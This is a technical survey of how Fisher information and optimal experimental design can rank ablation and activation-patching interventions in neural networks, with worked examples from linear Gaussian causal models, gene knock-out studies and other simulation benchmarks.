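# Choosing Which Ablations to Run on a Neural Network: Fisher Information and Optimal Intervention Design

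## Ablations, causal models and Fisher information

Researchers use ablation to find out what the parts of a neural network do. They remove or replace the activity of one part, run the network again and measure how the output changes. The difficulty is the number of possible ablations. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test case. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. That allows 144 ablations of a single head, 10,296 of a pair, 487,344 of a trio, and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) if every subset counts.

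Testing every possible set of heads soon becomes impractical. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested each head individually and every pair in GPT-2 small, but for larger sets they used only the 14 most influential heads. Those 14 have 16,384 subsets, which makes about 34 million combinations across 2,048 pairs of prompts. Anyone with less compute or a larger network has to choose which ablations would be most informative.

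Statisticians have a theory for such questions, called optimal experimental design. It ranks experiments before anyone runs them by how precisely their data would determine an unknown quantity. Much of the classical theory uses Fisher information to measure this precision. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace the theory from early twentieth-century agricultural trials to current work on sensors, clinical trials and physical simulations. An ablation is a kind of intervention, and for one simple class of causal models, Fisher information gives an explicit ranking of interventions.

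### Ablation and patching

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a feature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as a direction in the network's activation space. A component's activation is its value on a given input. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then letting the later layers compute as usual. The effect of the ablation is the resulting change in the output score the researcher has chosen to measure.

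Ablations differ in the value they write over a component's activation. Zero ablation uses zero, which is easy but arbitrary. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. If a neuron's activation stays near 7 on all ordinary text, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its activation on another input, drawn at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth kind, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the network's performance least on average. No formula gives this constant, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

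Li and Janson also explain why the choice of replacement value matters. Overwriting an activation can hurt performance through deletion, where the later layers lose information they needed. It can also do so through what they call spoofing, where the new value gives the later layers misleading information, either by making the input look like a different one or by contradicting information from the intact components. A researcher who wants to know how much a component contributes is interested in the effect of deletion. The optimal constant keeps spoofing as low as any fixed replacement can, though some may remain. An ablation experiment is therefore defined by both the component and its replacement value, but the counts for GPT-2 small don't include the choice of value.

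Activation patching is a more targeted relative of ablation. The replacement now comes from a contrasting input, chosen so that the two inputs differ in one respect only. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
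2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries some information about which landmark the prompt named. The comparison excludes components that only represent that the text is English, or that a place name should come next, because both prompts share those properties.

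Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. They divide the change caused by the patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch. The patch has recovered (0 + 4)/(4 + 4), or half, of the clean behaviour.

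Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different properties. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and a component can pass either test without passing the other.

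All of this costs at least one model run for each component and each prompt. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Let a be a component's activation on the current input, a′ its activation on the contrasting input, δ = a′ − a the difference, and M the output score as a function of the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets the exact effect beside the estimate:

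exact effect: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The symbol ∇M(a) is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. The estimate is therefore the gradient times the change in activation. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation and the patch would move the activation by 2 units, the estimated effect is 1. This method needs much less computation than exact patching because one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, yields the gradients for all components together. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component on a pair of prompts, whereas exact patching of GPT-2 small's heads would take 144 patched runs. The estimate treats the network's response as linear, so it is inaccurate where the response is nonlinear.

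### What researchers want to learn

Researchers use these measurements to find which components cause a given behaviour (localization) and the connections through which those components act. They call a set of components that jointly produce a behaviour, together with their connections, a circuit. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

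Finding how components connect is harder than finding which ones matter. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and patching head B does too. A may act on the output only through B, or it may act directly while B reads from A and merely strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching does not distinguish these cases. Path patching does, by letting the patch reach only one chosen later component. When two components are ablated together, the effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects, and the difference is called their interaction.

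### Causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model states such claims exactly. It has a set of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from certain other variables, its parents, and possibly from random noise. Arrows from parents to children form the causal graph. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small neural network in this form:

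H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output.

The intervention do(X = u), in notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, replaces the rule for X with the constant u and leaves every other rule unchanged. The parents of X then no longer influence it, while its children respond to u as they would to any other value. This differs from observing that X equals u. For example, if two heads in the same layer both read from one earlier head, their activations will tend to rise and fall together, so observing one predicts the other. But forcing one of them to zero doesn't change the other.

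In this notation, zero ablation of a neuron is do(neuron = 0), and mean ablation is do(neuron = its average). Activation patching is an intervention whose value u changes from prompt to prompt.

The theory of design becomes simplest when every rule is a weighted sum with Gaussian noise, that is, noise that follows the bell curve:

Xₖ = Σⱼ βₖⱼ Xⱼ + εₖ, where εₖ has mean 0 and variance σₖ²

The sum runs over the parents of Xₖ, and the noise terms are independent of each other. Each weight βₖⱼ gives the strength of one arrow. *Jointly interventional and observational data* (2013) calls this a Gaussian causal model; the fuller term is linear Gaussian causal model. An intervention sets all the weights on arrows into the chosen variable to zero and removes that variable's noise. *Joint likelihood calculation for intervention and observational data* (2013) shows that the resulting distribution is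 again Gaussian. A researcher can therefore write out in advance how probable each possible outcome would be for any intervention and any assumed weights, which is what calculating Fisher information requires.

### Fisher information

Let y be the data from an experiment and θ an unknown number that the experimenter wants to estimate. The model assigns the data a probability density p(y; θ). The derivative of log p(y; θ) with respect to θ is the score, a different thing from the output score of a network. At the true value of θ the score averages zero over repetitions of the experiment. Its variance is the Fisher information, in the standard definition that *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) gives:

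I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(y; θ)/∂θ)²]

When a small change in θ would make the observed data much more or much less probable, the score varies widely and the information is high. The information is zero when θ has no effect on the data.

The slope of a regression line shows how this works. Take the smallest causal model, a single arrow from X to Y with unknown weight β, and let the experimenter set X to the values x₁, …, xₙ in turn. Each outcome is yᵢ = βxᵢ + εᵢ, with noise of known variance σ². Apart from a constant, the log density of one outcome is −(yᵢ − βxᵢ)²/(2σ²). Its derivative with respect to β is xᵢ(yᵢ − βxᵢ)/σ², which equals xᵢεᵢ/σ². The average of its square is xᵢ²/σ², because εᵢ² averages σ². Summed over the runs, the information about the slope is

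I(β) = (x₁² + … + xₙ²)/σ²

This formula contains neither the outcomes nor β, so the experimenter can evaluate it before collecting any data. With σ² = 1, four runs at x = 1 give an information of 4, and two runs at x = 2 give 8. The two stronger interventions are more informative because the slope's contribution to the outcome grows with x while the noise stays the same.

An unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, has a variance of at least 1/I(θ), which is called the Cramér–Rao bound. The bounds in the example are 1/4 and 1/8, and the ordinary least-squares estimate of the slope attains them.

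With several unknowns θ₁, …, θₚ there is one score for each, and the Fisher information matrix F collects the average products of every pair of scores. Its inverse, where it exists, bounds the variances: the variance of any unbiased estimate of θⱼ is at least the j-th diagonal entry of F⁻¹. For a linear model in which each run measures yᵢ = f(xᵢ)ᵀθ + εᵢ, where the vector f(xᵢ) holds the known multipliers of the unknowns in that run, Huan and colleagues give

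F = (1/σ²) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Fisher information matrices add across independent experiments. The log densities add, so the scores add too, and the cross-terms average to zero. If an experimenter runs each experiment k on a list of candidates nₖ times, the total information is F = Σₖ nₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the information from one run. The list and the numbers nₖ together are the design, so choosing a design means choosing how to divide a fixed number of runs among the candidates.

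### Choosing between designs

Matrices have no natural order, so the experimenter must reduce F to a single number before comparing designs. There are several ways to do this, each suited to a different goal.

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of F. In a linear Gaussian model, this gives the smallest joint confidence region for all the unknowns.

An A-optimal design minimizes the trace of F⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is equivalent to minimizing the average variance of the estimates of the individual unknowns.

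c-optimality is for an experimenter who cares about one combination of the unknowns, cᵀθ, such as a single effect or the difference between two. It picks the design with the smallest cᵀF⁻¹c, the variance of that one quantity.

A small ablation experiment shows how far these can disagree. Let y be a network's output score on a randomly chosen prompt, with mean α when a certain head is intact and α + β when the researcher ablates it. The baseline α and the effect β are unknown, and the random choice of prompt adds noise with variance σ². Researchers would normally run each prompt both ways, but suppose here that every run uses a new prompt. The researcher has 12 runs, n₀ with the head intact and n₁ with it ablated. The determinant of F is n₀n₁/σ⁴. The baseline estimate has variance σ²/n₀, and the effect estimate has variance σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

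| Criterion | Intact runs | Ablated runs |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | 6 | 6 |
| A-optimality | 7 | 5 |
| c-optimality for the effect β | 6 | 6 |
| c-optimality for the baseline α | 12 | 0 |

The A-optimal design includes more intact runs than ablated ones because intact runs improve the estimates of both unknowns. The design also depends on the units. If the researcher records the effect, but not the baseline, in tenths of a unit, the variance of the effect is multiplied by a hundred and the best split becomes six intact runs and six ablated ones. Sato (2026), in *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design*, restates the general rule that rescaling the unknowns never changes a D-optimal design but can change an A-optimal one.

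### Expected information gain

A Bayesian experimenter begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about θ before the experiment, and updates it to a posterior afterwards. Expected information gain is the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from prior to posterior, averaged over the outcomes that the prior and the model together predict. Tarek (2026) stresses in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* that if the prior is badly wrong, the predicted outcomes are wrong too, and the calculated gain may bear little relation to what the experimenter would actually learn.

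For a linear Gaussian model with known noise, the gain reduces to Fisher information in a few steps. Let the prior be Gaussian with covariance matrix Γ. The inverse Γ⁻¹ is the prior precision, and it behaves like information the experimenter already holds. The posterior is again Gaussian, and its precision is simply the sum F + Γ⁻¹. The entropy of a Gaussian with covariance C is ½ log det C plus a constant that depends only on the number of unknowns. Prior entropy minus posterior entropy is then

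gain = ½ [log det(F + Γ⁻¹) − log det(Γ⁻¹)]

The posterior covariance is the same whatever the outcome, so the gain does not need to be averaged over outcomes. It equals half the increase in the log determinant of the information matrix, with the prior precision included. Alexanderian (2022), in *A brief note on the Bayesian D-optimality criterion*, proves the same result from the average divergence between posterior and prior.

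For the regression slope with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, the four weak runs provide ½ log₂(1 + 4), or 1.16 bits, and the two strong runs provide ½ log₂(1 + 8), or 1.58 bits. The strong runs have twice the Fisher information but provide much less than twice as many bits, because the experimenter already knows more about the slope by the time the later data arrive.

The formula is a version of D-optimality that adds the prior precision to F, which lets it compare designs even when there are fewer runs than unknown effects. With 100 runs and 144 unknown effects, for example, the determinant of F is zero under every design, so plain D-optimality cannot tell the designs apart.

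It also answers the question of what to do next. Let C be the covariance that expresses current knowledge, and consider one further measurement y = fᵀθ + ε with noise variance σ². Its gain is

½ log(1 + fᵀCf/σ²)

The term fᵀCf is the experimenter's current uncertainty about the noise-free result. The best next experiment is therefore the one for which this uncertainty is largest relative to the noise.

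### From linear models to ablations

These formulas depend on the linear Gaussian assumptions. When the response is nonlinear, F generally depends on θ, which the experimenter does not know. Huan and colleagues describe the usual ways to handle this: evaluating F at a best guess of θ, guarding against the worst case, or averaging over a prior. Expected information gain is defined the same way in nonlinear models but no longer has a closed form.

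Neural networks also depart from the assumptions in other ways. Asiaee notes that a network has no randomness of its own, since the input and intervention determine every later activation exactly. The noise variance σ² is then zero, so a formula that divides by it can't rank interventions. Randomness enters only when the researcher samples prompts and estimates an average over them. It is also unclear what θ should stand for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they can read every weight. They lack a simpler account, such as a list of average effects or a small causal graph. Measurements also differ in how much compute they need, because one backward pass gives rough estimates for every component, while each exact effect requires a separate run.

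No published experiment seems to have ranked ablations by the linear Gaussian formula itself, so the evidence comes from related work in genetics, network pruning and language-model circuits. Does ranking by Fisher information still identify the most informative interventions when the system is nonlinear, the noise comes only from the choice of prompts, and some measurements take far more compute than others?

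## A three-variable Gaussian network: ranking interventions by Fisher information

A linear Gaussian causal model with three variables is small enough to rank its interventions by hand. *Joint likelihood calculation for intervention and observational data*, a technical note by Grégory Nuel, Andrea Rau and Florence Jaffrézic, supplies both the model and the formulas. The three had genes in mind. Each variable is the activity of one gene, and the usual intervention is a knock-out, which switches a gene off. Their example is

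X₁ = ε₁

X₂ = −0.8 X₁ + ε₂

X₃ = 0.9 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ + ε₃

with noise standard deviations of 0.3, 1.1 and 0.6. The note also gives each variable a constant baseline. Here each variable stands for its deviation from its average, so the baselines drop out.

X₁ influences X₃ by two routes. The direct arrow has weight 0.9, and the route through X₂ contributes −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, for a total effect of 0.5. An experimenter who raised X₁ by one unit and looked only at X₃ would see it rise by 0.5 on average, as if a single arrow of weight 0.5 connected the two. The same ambiguity arises when an attention head affects the output both directly and through a later head.

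### Information about each weight

Suppose the experimenter records all three variables in every run and wants to estimate the three weights. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight on the arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ. If nobody has set Xⱼ, the score for wᵢⱼ is xᵢεⱼ/σⱼ², as for the regression slope, except that the parent's value xᵢ may now be random. The Fisher information for two weights into the same variable, wᵢⱼ and wₖⱼ, is the average product of their scores, xᵢxₖεⱼ²/σⱼ⁴. The noise εⱼ is independent of the parents and its square averages σⱼ², which leaves

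information on wᵢⱼ and wₖⱼ = E[XᵢXₖ]/σⱼ²

The second moment E[XᵢXₖ] is the average of XᵢXₖ under the chosen intervention. An intervention that sets Xⱼ gives zero information about the weights into Xⱼ, because Xⱼ no longer responds to its parents. Scores for weights into different variables have an average product of zero, so the matrix splits into one block for the arrow into X₂ and another for the two arrows into X₃.

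Intervening on a variable can therefore give more information about the arrows leaving it, but the same run gives none about the arrows entering it. In a passive sample, one with no intervention, E[X₁²] is 0.09, so the information about the arrow from X₁ to X₂ is 0.09/1.21, or about 0.07. Forcing X₁ to 1 raises E[X₁²] to 1 and the information to 0.83, about eleven times as much.

X₂ varies far more without intervention. Its passive second moment is 0.64 × 0.09 + 1.21 = 1.27, and the noise in X₃ is fairly small, so passive observation already gives a good deal of information about the arrow from X₂ to X₃.

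### Ranking the next sample

The note gives these formulas but doesn't use them to rank interventions, so the ranking below is a new calculation from the note's weights. It assumes that the experimenter knows the averages and the noise levels, already has 20 passive samples, and can do one more run.

Those 20 samples give an expected information of 1.488 for the arrow into X₂. For the arrows from X₁ and X₂ into X₃, they give a 2 × 2 information matrix with 5 and 70.42 on the diagonal and −4 off it, whose determinant is 336.1. One run of do(X₁ = 1) raises 1.488 to 2.314, a factor of 1.556. It also changes the diagonal entries of the 2 × 2 matrix to 7.78 and 75.56 and the off-diagonal entries to −6.22, which raises the determinant to 549.0, a factor of 1.633. The log determinant of the whole information matrix therefore rises by log(1.556 × 1.633), or 0.93.

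The same calculation for the other candidates gives the following table. All logarithms are natural, and the last three columns show variances after the extra run.

| Next run | Rise in log determinant | Sum of the three weights' variances | Variance of the X₂-to-X₃ weight | Variance of the total effect of X₁ on X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.897 | 0.0149 | 0.368 |
| do(X₁ = 1) | 0.93 | 0.584 | 0.0142 | 0.237 |
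| do(X₂ = 3) | 0.37 | 0.880 | 0.0108 | 0.359 |
| Passive sample | 0.15 | 0.854 | 0.0142 | 0.351 |
| do(X₂ = 1) | 0.09 | 0.885 | 0.0143 | 0.359 |
| do(X₃ = any value) | 0.05 | 0.865 | 0.0149 | 0.360 |
| do(X₁ = 0) | 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.0142 | 0.368 |

Judged by the rise in the log determinant (D-optimality), do(X₁ = 1) is easily the best choice. The expected information gain is roughly half that rise, about 0.7 bits for this run and 0.1 for a passive sample. X₁ does well because two arrows leave it and because it varied little in the passive data. The comparison with X₂ slightly favors X₁, because 1 is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean of X₁, while the value of 3 used for X₂ is only 2.7 from its mean. But setting X₁ to 0.8, also 2.7 standard deviations out, still gives a rise of 0.66, against 0.37 for X₂.

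The value matters as much as the choice of variable. For do(X₁ = u) the rise is

2 log(1 + u²/1.8) + log 1.05

where 1.8 is the sum of squares of X₁ that the experimenter expects from the 20 passive samples. At u = 0.3, one standard deviation from the mean, this intervention is worth exactly as much as a passive sample. Any smaller value is worth less. X₂ has to reach about 1.56 before forcing it beats watching, and about 5.9 to match do(X₁ = 1).

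This is because forcing a variable also removes its natural variation. The experimenter gains u² but gives up the variance the variable would otherwise have had, along with all information about its incoming arrows. *FOCUS* (2026), which presents a method for choosing interventions one after another, proves that only the two ends of the permitted range are worth considering, because the mean outcome is linear in u and the covariance doesn't depend on u.

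Setting X₁ to its mean is the worst intervention on X₁. The rise is log 1.05, or about 0.05, a third of what a passive sample provides. With X₁ held at zero, neither of its outgoing arrows affects X₂ or X₃, so the run gives information only about the arrow from X₂ to X₃. Mean ablation does the same to a component of a neural network, but it is still useful for pruning, where the goal is to measure how much deleting the component would hurt performance.

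### How the goal changes the ranking

The ranking in the table depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate. For the arrow from X₂ to X₃ alone, the best choice is do(X₂ = 3), which cuts the variance from 0.0149 to 0.0108. The intervention that ranks first overall, do(X₁ = 1), reduces it only to 0.0142, as does setting X₁ to any other value or taking a passive sample.

This happens because X₁ also acts on X₃, so isolating the weight on X₂ requires changes in X₂ that X₁ does not explain. Those changes come from the noise ε₂, which no setting of X₁ can increase. Forcing X₂ to 3 produces a large change in X₂ that does not depend on X₁.

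A-optimality, which minimizes the sum of the variances, gives yet another ranking. It still ranks do(X₁ = 1) first, but it puts do(X₂ = 3) behind a passive sample and even behind do(X₃), which is useful only because the experimenter still observes X₁ and X₂. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the arrow from X₁ to X₂, which has a variance of 0.67. Setting X₂ gives no information about that arrow, only about one whose variance is already 0.015.

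The last column is the closest to an ordinary ablation experiment, where the researcher wants a component's total effect on the output. That effect is w₁₃ + w₁₂w₂₃, a product as well as a sum, so c-optimality does not apply to it directly. Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER-FM*, derive the extension for a known causal graph and large samples. The variance of a causal quantity is approximately

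gᵀF⁻¹g

where g lists how fast the quantity changes with each weight, and F is the total information from passive and interventional data. For the total effect of X₁ on X₃, g is 0.5 for w₁₂, 1 for w₁₃ and −0.8 for w₂₃. Setting X₁ to 1 cuts the variance by about a third. Setting it to 0 leaves the variance at 0.368, so a run with X₁ held at its mean teaches nothing at all about what X₁ does to X₃ in total.

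Gao and colleagues also explain that an intervention makes the largest difference when passive data cannot distinguish two sets of weights that imply different answers to the causal question. F is then singular in a direction that matters for the question, and no amount of passive data can give a reliable estimate of the quantity. An intervention that is informative along that direction makes estimation possible, while one that is informative only along other directions may greatly increase the determinant without helping to answer the question.

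The ranking also changes as data accumulate. Under D-optimality, an experimenter who recomputes the table after each run would choose do(X₁ = 1) seven times in a row. By then X₁ has varied enough that the eighth run should be do(X₂ = 3), which scores 0.255 against 0.252 for another do(X₁ = 1). With many runs and no earlier data, the D-optimal design assigns about three quarters of the runs to X₁ and one quarter to X₂, if these are the only intervention values available. It includes no passive samples and no interventions on X₃.

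### An unplanned mixture of interventions

Nuel, Rau and Jaffrézic reported one mixture of conditions, which they did not optimize, alongside purely passive data. Each dataset has 200 samples. The mixture has 40 samples in each of five conditions: do(X₁ = −0.5), do(X₂ = 0.5), do(X₃ = 0.1), a double intervention with X₁ = −1.5 and X₂ = 2.5, and no intervention. These values are on the original scale, which includes the baselines. The analysis also has to estimate the baselines and noise levels.

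The Cramér–Rao bounds for passive data closely match the spread of estimates across 2,000 simulated data sets. For the mixture, the note gives a matrix from another 2,000 simulations, from which the standard deviations can be calculated.

| Weight | Standard deviation, passive data | Standard deviation, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ to X₂ | 0.260 | about 0.19 |
| X₁ to X₃ | 0.145 | about 0.08 |
| X₂ to X₃ | 0.039 | about 0.06 |

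The mixture improves the estimates for both arrows leaving X₁, but it increases the uncertainty of the estimate for the arrow from X₂ to X₃ by about half. The 40 runs that set X₃ provide no information about that arrow's weight. In the other 160, X₂ varies no more than it does in passive data, because the chosen values are moderate and setting X₂ removes its natural noise.

The double intervention makes the estimate even less precise because it combines a low X₁ with a high X₂, which pushes the correlation between the two from −0.21 in passive data to −0.69. When two parents move together, the data show that X₃ changed but not which parent changed it. An experimenter could have used the same formula to find in advance that setting X₂ to −2.5 in the double intervention would give a standard deviation of about 0.034, which is lower than passive data gives for the same number of runs.

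The note ends by saying that future research should determine whether Fisher information can pick the best knock-outs. The published follow-up, *Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* (Rau, Jaffrézic and Nuel, 2013), also leaves this question for later, but it compares several fixed designs on a simulated network of ten genes and 21 arrows, with the causal order unknown. At a noise level of 0.1, the mean squared error of the estimated weights was 0.059 with 20 unperturbed samples. It fell to 0.048 when one knock-out of each gene replaced ten of those samples, and to 0.038 when five double knock-outs were added to the resulting 20 samples.

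Rau and colleagues conclude that multiple knock-outs add valuable information beyond single ones. That is plausible, but the last design had 25 samples and the others had 20, so the comparison doesn't show that five double knock-outs are more informative than five extra single ones. Part of the improvement over unperturbed data also comes from learning which genes act on which. The three-variable example avoids that problem by taking the graph as given.

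### When the model is nonlinear

Unlike in the regression example, the information in the three-variable network depends on the unknowns, because the variance of X₂ depends on w₁₂, a weight the experiment is meant to estimate. The dependence hardly matters here, since changing w₁₂ from −0.8 to −1.6 would change no figure in the log-determinant column by more than 0.01.

In a nonlinear model the dependence can be severe. Take a single unit whose output levels off, y = tanh(βx) + ε. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and flattens towards 1. The information about β from one run at x is

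x²(1 − tanh²(βx))²/σ²

If β is 1, the best input is about x = 0.77. At x = 3 the unit has almost stopped responding, and the information is more than 200 times smaller, so the rule from the linear case, that larger interventions are better, no longer holds. If β is 3, the best input is about x = 0.26, and an experimenter who assumed that β was 1 and used x = 0.77 would get about 4 percent of the information available at the best input.

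The best experiment for estimating β thus depends on β. Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best at a guessed value of the unknowns. In the staged version that *Identifying locally optimal designs for nonlinear models* (2012) describes, the experimenter runs a small initial design, estimates the unknowns, and extends the design in the way that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes another simple precaution, which is to compute a locally optimal design for each of several guesses.

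How much a wrong guess harms a design depends on the problem. *Optimal designs for nonlinear regression models with respect to non-informative priors* (2013) reports that several statisticians have criticized locally optimal designs as too sensitive to the assumed values. But according to *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023), designs for finding the lowest effective dose of a drug held up moderately well when the assumed parameters were wrong, though they were highly sensitive to a wrong choice of curve. The form of the model is probably also the greater worry for ablations, because a researcher rarely knows in advance how the effects of different components combine.

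#### A test with simulated materials

Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, applied staged D-optimal design to a strongly nonlinear system to find out how temperature and moisture affect a material's stiffness, relaxation and damage. All the tests were computer simulations of a stretched plate with a hole, so the results could be checked against the true answer. The model had 13 possible causal arrows, eight of them real, and 19 unknowns in all.

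The existing data came from four tests in natural weather, where warm air was almost always dry. Temperature and moisture had a correlation of −0.998. The experimenter could choose four more tests from a list of nine, all run in a climate chamber that sets temperature and moisture independently. There are 126 possible choices.

Kraus fitted a model to the weather data alone and used it to predict the outcome of each chamber test. From each prediction he calculated an approximate information matrix, picked the test that raised the log determinant most, and repeated this until he had four. He then evaluated all 126 sets at the true parameter values. Starting from three different models, the procedure picked sets that ranked second or third. An intuitive design that varied one factor at a time ranked 62nd. The log determinant was −122.9 for the selected sets and −130.7 for the intuitive design,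 so the selected sets give a confidence region with about one-fiftieth the volume.

On average, the starting models, fitted to the weather data, got about three of the 13 arrows wrong, yet they were good enough to choose the next tests. All three selections included a cold, dry test, a combination missing from the original data. The result supports the view that a local design can work despite poor parameter estimates. It doesn't test whether the design would also work if the model had the wrong form, because the same family of equations generated the data and the predictions.

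But the better design did not lead to better conclusions about the arrows. Kraus repeated the analysis three times with each of three designs of different rank. All nine runs found every true arrow, but eight also included the same false one. The exception used the intuitive design. The false arrow was due to bias from measurement noise, and D-optimality reduces variance, not bias. With so few repetitions, a small advantage could also have gone unnoticed.

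The ranking depended on how the errors in a balance of forces were scaled, because the matrix was computed from those errors and not from a probability model of the measurement noise, as true Fisher information would be. In an earlier version of the study, the selected design ranked first and the intuitive one 71st under one scaling, but they ranked 75th and 28th under another. Kraus fixed the problem by using one reference force throughout. In true Fisher information, the noise variance sets the scale, so anyone who uses a substitute has to justify its scale separately.

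#### Comparing the criteria on differential equations

In *LLM-IDEA*, Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026) asked which criterion selects the most useful experiments in practice. They took 62 systems of differential equations with unknown constants. Each had data from one starting point, in a detailed and a sparse version, giving 124 tasks. The possible next experiments were runs from 11 other starting points.

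They simulated the experiment for each candidate with 1 percent noise, refitted the constants, and averaged the error over five repetitions. They could then compare each rule's choice with the measured errors. The table gives the median errors in the logarithm of the constants, where 0.001 means an error of about 0.1 percent.

| Rule for choosing the next experiment | Median error |
|---|---|
| A-optimality | 0.00160 |
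| Number of estimable constants, then balance between them | 0.00187 |
| D-optimality | 0.00196 |
| Largest disagreement between plausible models | 0.00281 |
| Random choice | 0.00876 |

The second row shows their own rule. A-optimality beat it on 64 tasks and lost on 14, while D-optimality was statistically indistinguishable from it. Expected information gain, in its linear Gaussian form, nearly always chose the same experiment as D-optimality, as the formula that links them predicts. The disagreement rule, which needs no information matrix, selects experiments where plausible models predict different outcomes. It did clearly better than chance but worse than the rules that use Fisher information.

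Results differed much more between random choice and any Fisher-based rule than among the Fisher-based rules themselves. However, two features of the test favour the Fisher-based rules. Shetty and Braga-Neto computed every design at the true constants, which a real experimenter would not know, so the test leaves out the effect of a bad guess. They also measured success by the average error of the separate constants, which A-optimality minimizes. A measure based on the joint confidence region would have favoured D-optimality.

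Every rule failed on one system, a simple electrical circuit. Three constants entered its equation only through two combinations, so the data could never separate them. Each of the 11 candidate experiments left one direction in parameter space undetermined, and the determinant of the information matrix stayed at zero whichever one was added. The calculation can therefore show, before anyone runs an experiment, that no experiment on the list will answer the question.

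## Gene knock-outs and the FOCUS algorithm: choosing interventions when the graph is unknown

The ranking of interventions in the three-variable network assumed a known causal graph. Biologists who study gene regulation usually don't know which genes act on which, so they have to find the graph first. They have developed several ways to choose knock-outs for this purpose.

### Why passive data cannot settle the direction of an arrow

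Two variables are enough to show the problem. In one network X acts on Y:

X = ε₁, Y = X + ε₂, with noise variances 1 and 1

In another, Y acts on X:

Y = ε₃, X = 0.5 Y + ε₄, with noise variances 2 and 0.5

In both networks, X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. These three numbers determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the two networks assign the same probability to any passive data. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. As *FOCUS* notes, extra assumptions can make the graphs distinguishable from passive data, such as equal noise variances or non-Gaussian noise.

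An intervention can also distinguish the two networks. Under do(X = 2), Y has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first network, but mean 0 and variance 2 in the second, where X has no influence on Y.

*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* gives an example with three variables. The chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the reversed chain X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ and the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ all fit passive data equally well. Perturbing X₁ affects X₂ and X₃ only in the first graph, so the experiment distinguishes that graph from the other two but can't distinguish those two from each other.

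Hauser and Bühlmann (2012) give the general rule for passive data in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which occur where two variables with no arrow between them both point at a third. The three-variable gene network of Nuel, Rau and Jaffrézic has an arrow between every pair, so it has no such colliders, and passive data fit all six possible orderings of its variables equally well.

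Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the weights in a graph the experimenter has already chosen, so it can't detect that the graph is wrong. In the first two-variable network, each passive sample gives an information of 1 about the weight from X to Y. In the second, each gives an information of 4 about the weight from Y to X. After 10,000 samples, the standard errors are 0.01 and 0.005. An experimenter who assumed either graph would get a precise estimate of its weight, and nothing in the data would show if the direction was wrong. The direction can't be added to the Fisher information matrix as another unknown, because the matrix's entries come from derivatives and an arrow can't change direction by a small amount.

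### Counting the arrows an intervention would orient

Hauser and Bühlmann choose interventions by how many arrows each would orient. Under their extended equivalence rule, two graphs remain indistinguishable only if they connect the same pairs of variables after the intervention removes the arrows into its target. Intervening on only one end of an arrow therefore always reveals its direction, because graphs that disagree about the direction will differ in whether the arrow is removed. Intervening on both ends removes the arrow from all of these graphs and reveals nothing about its direction.

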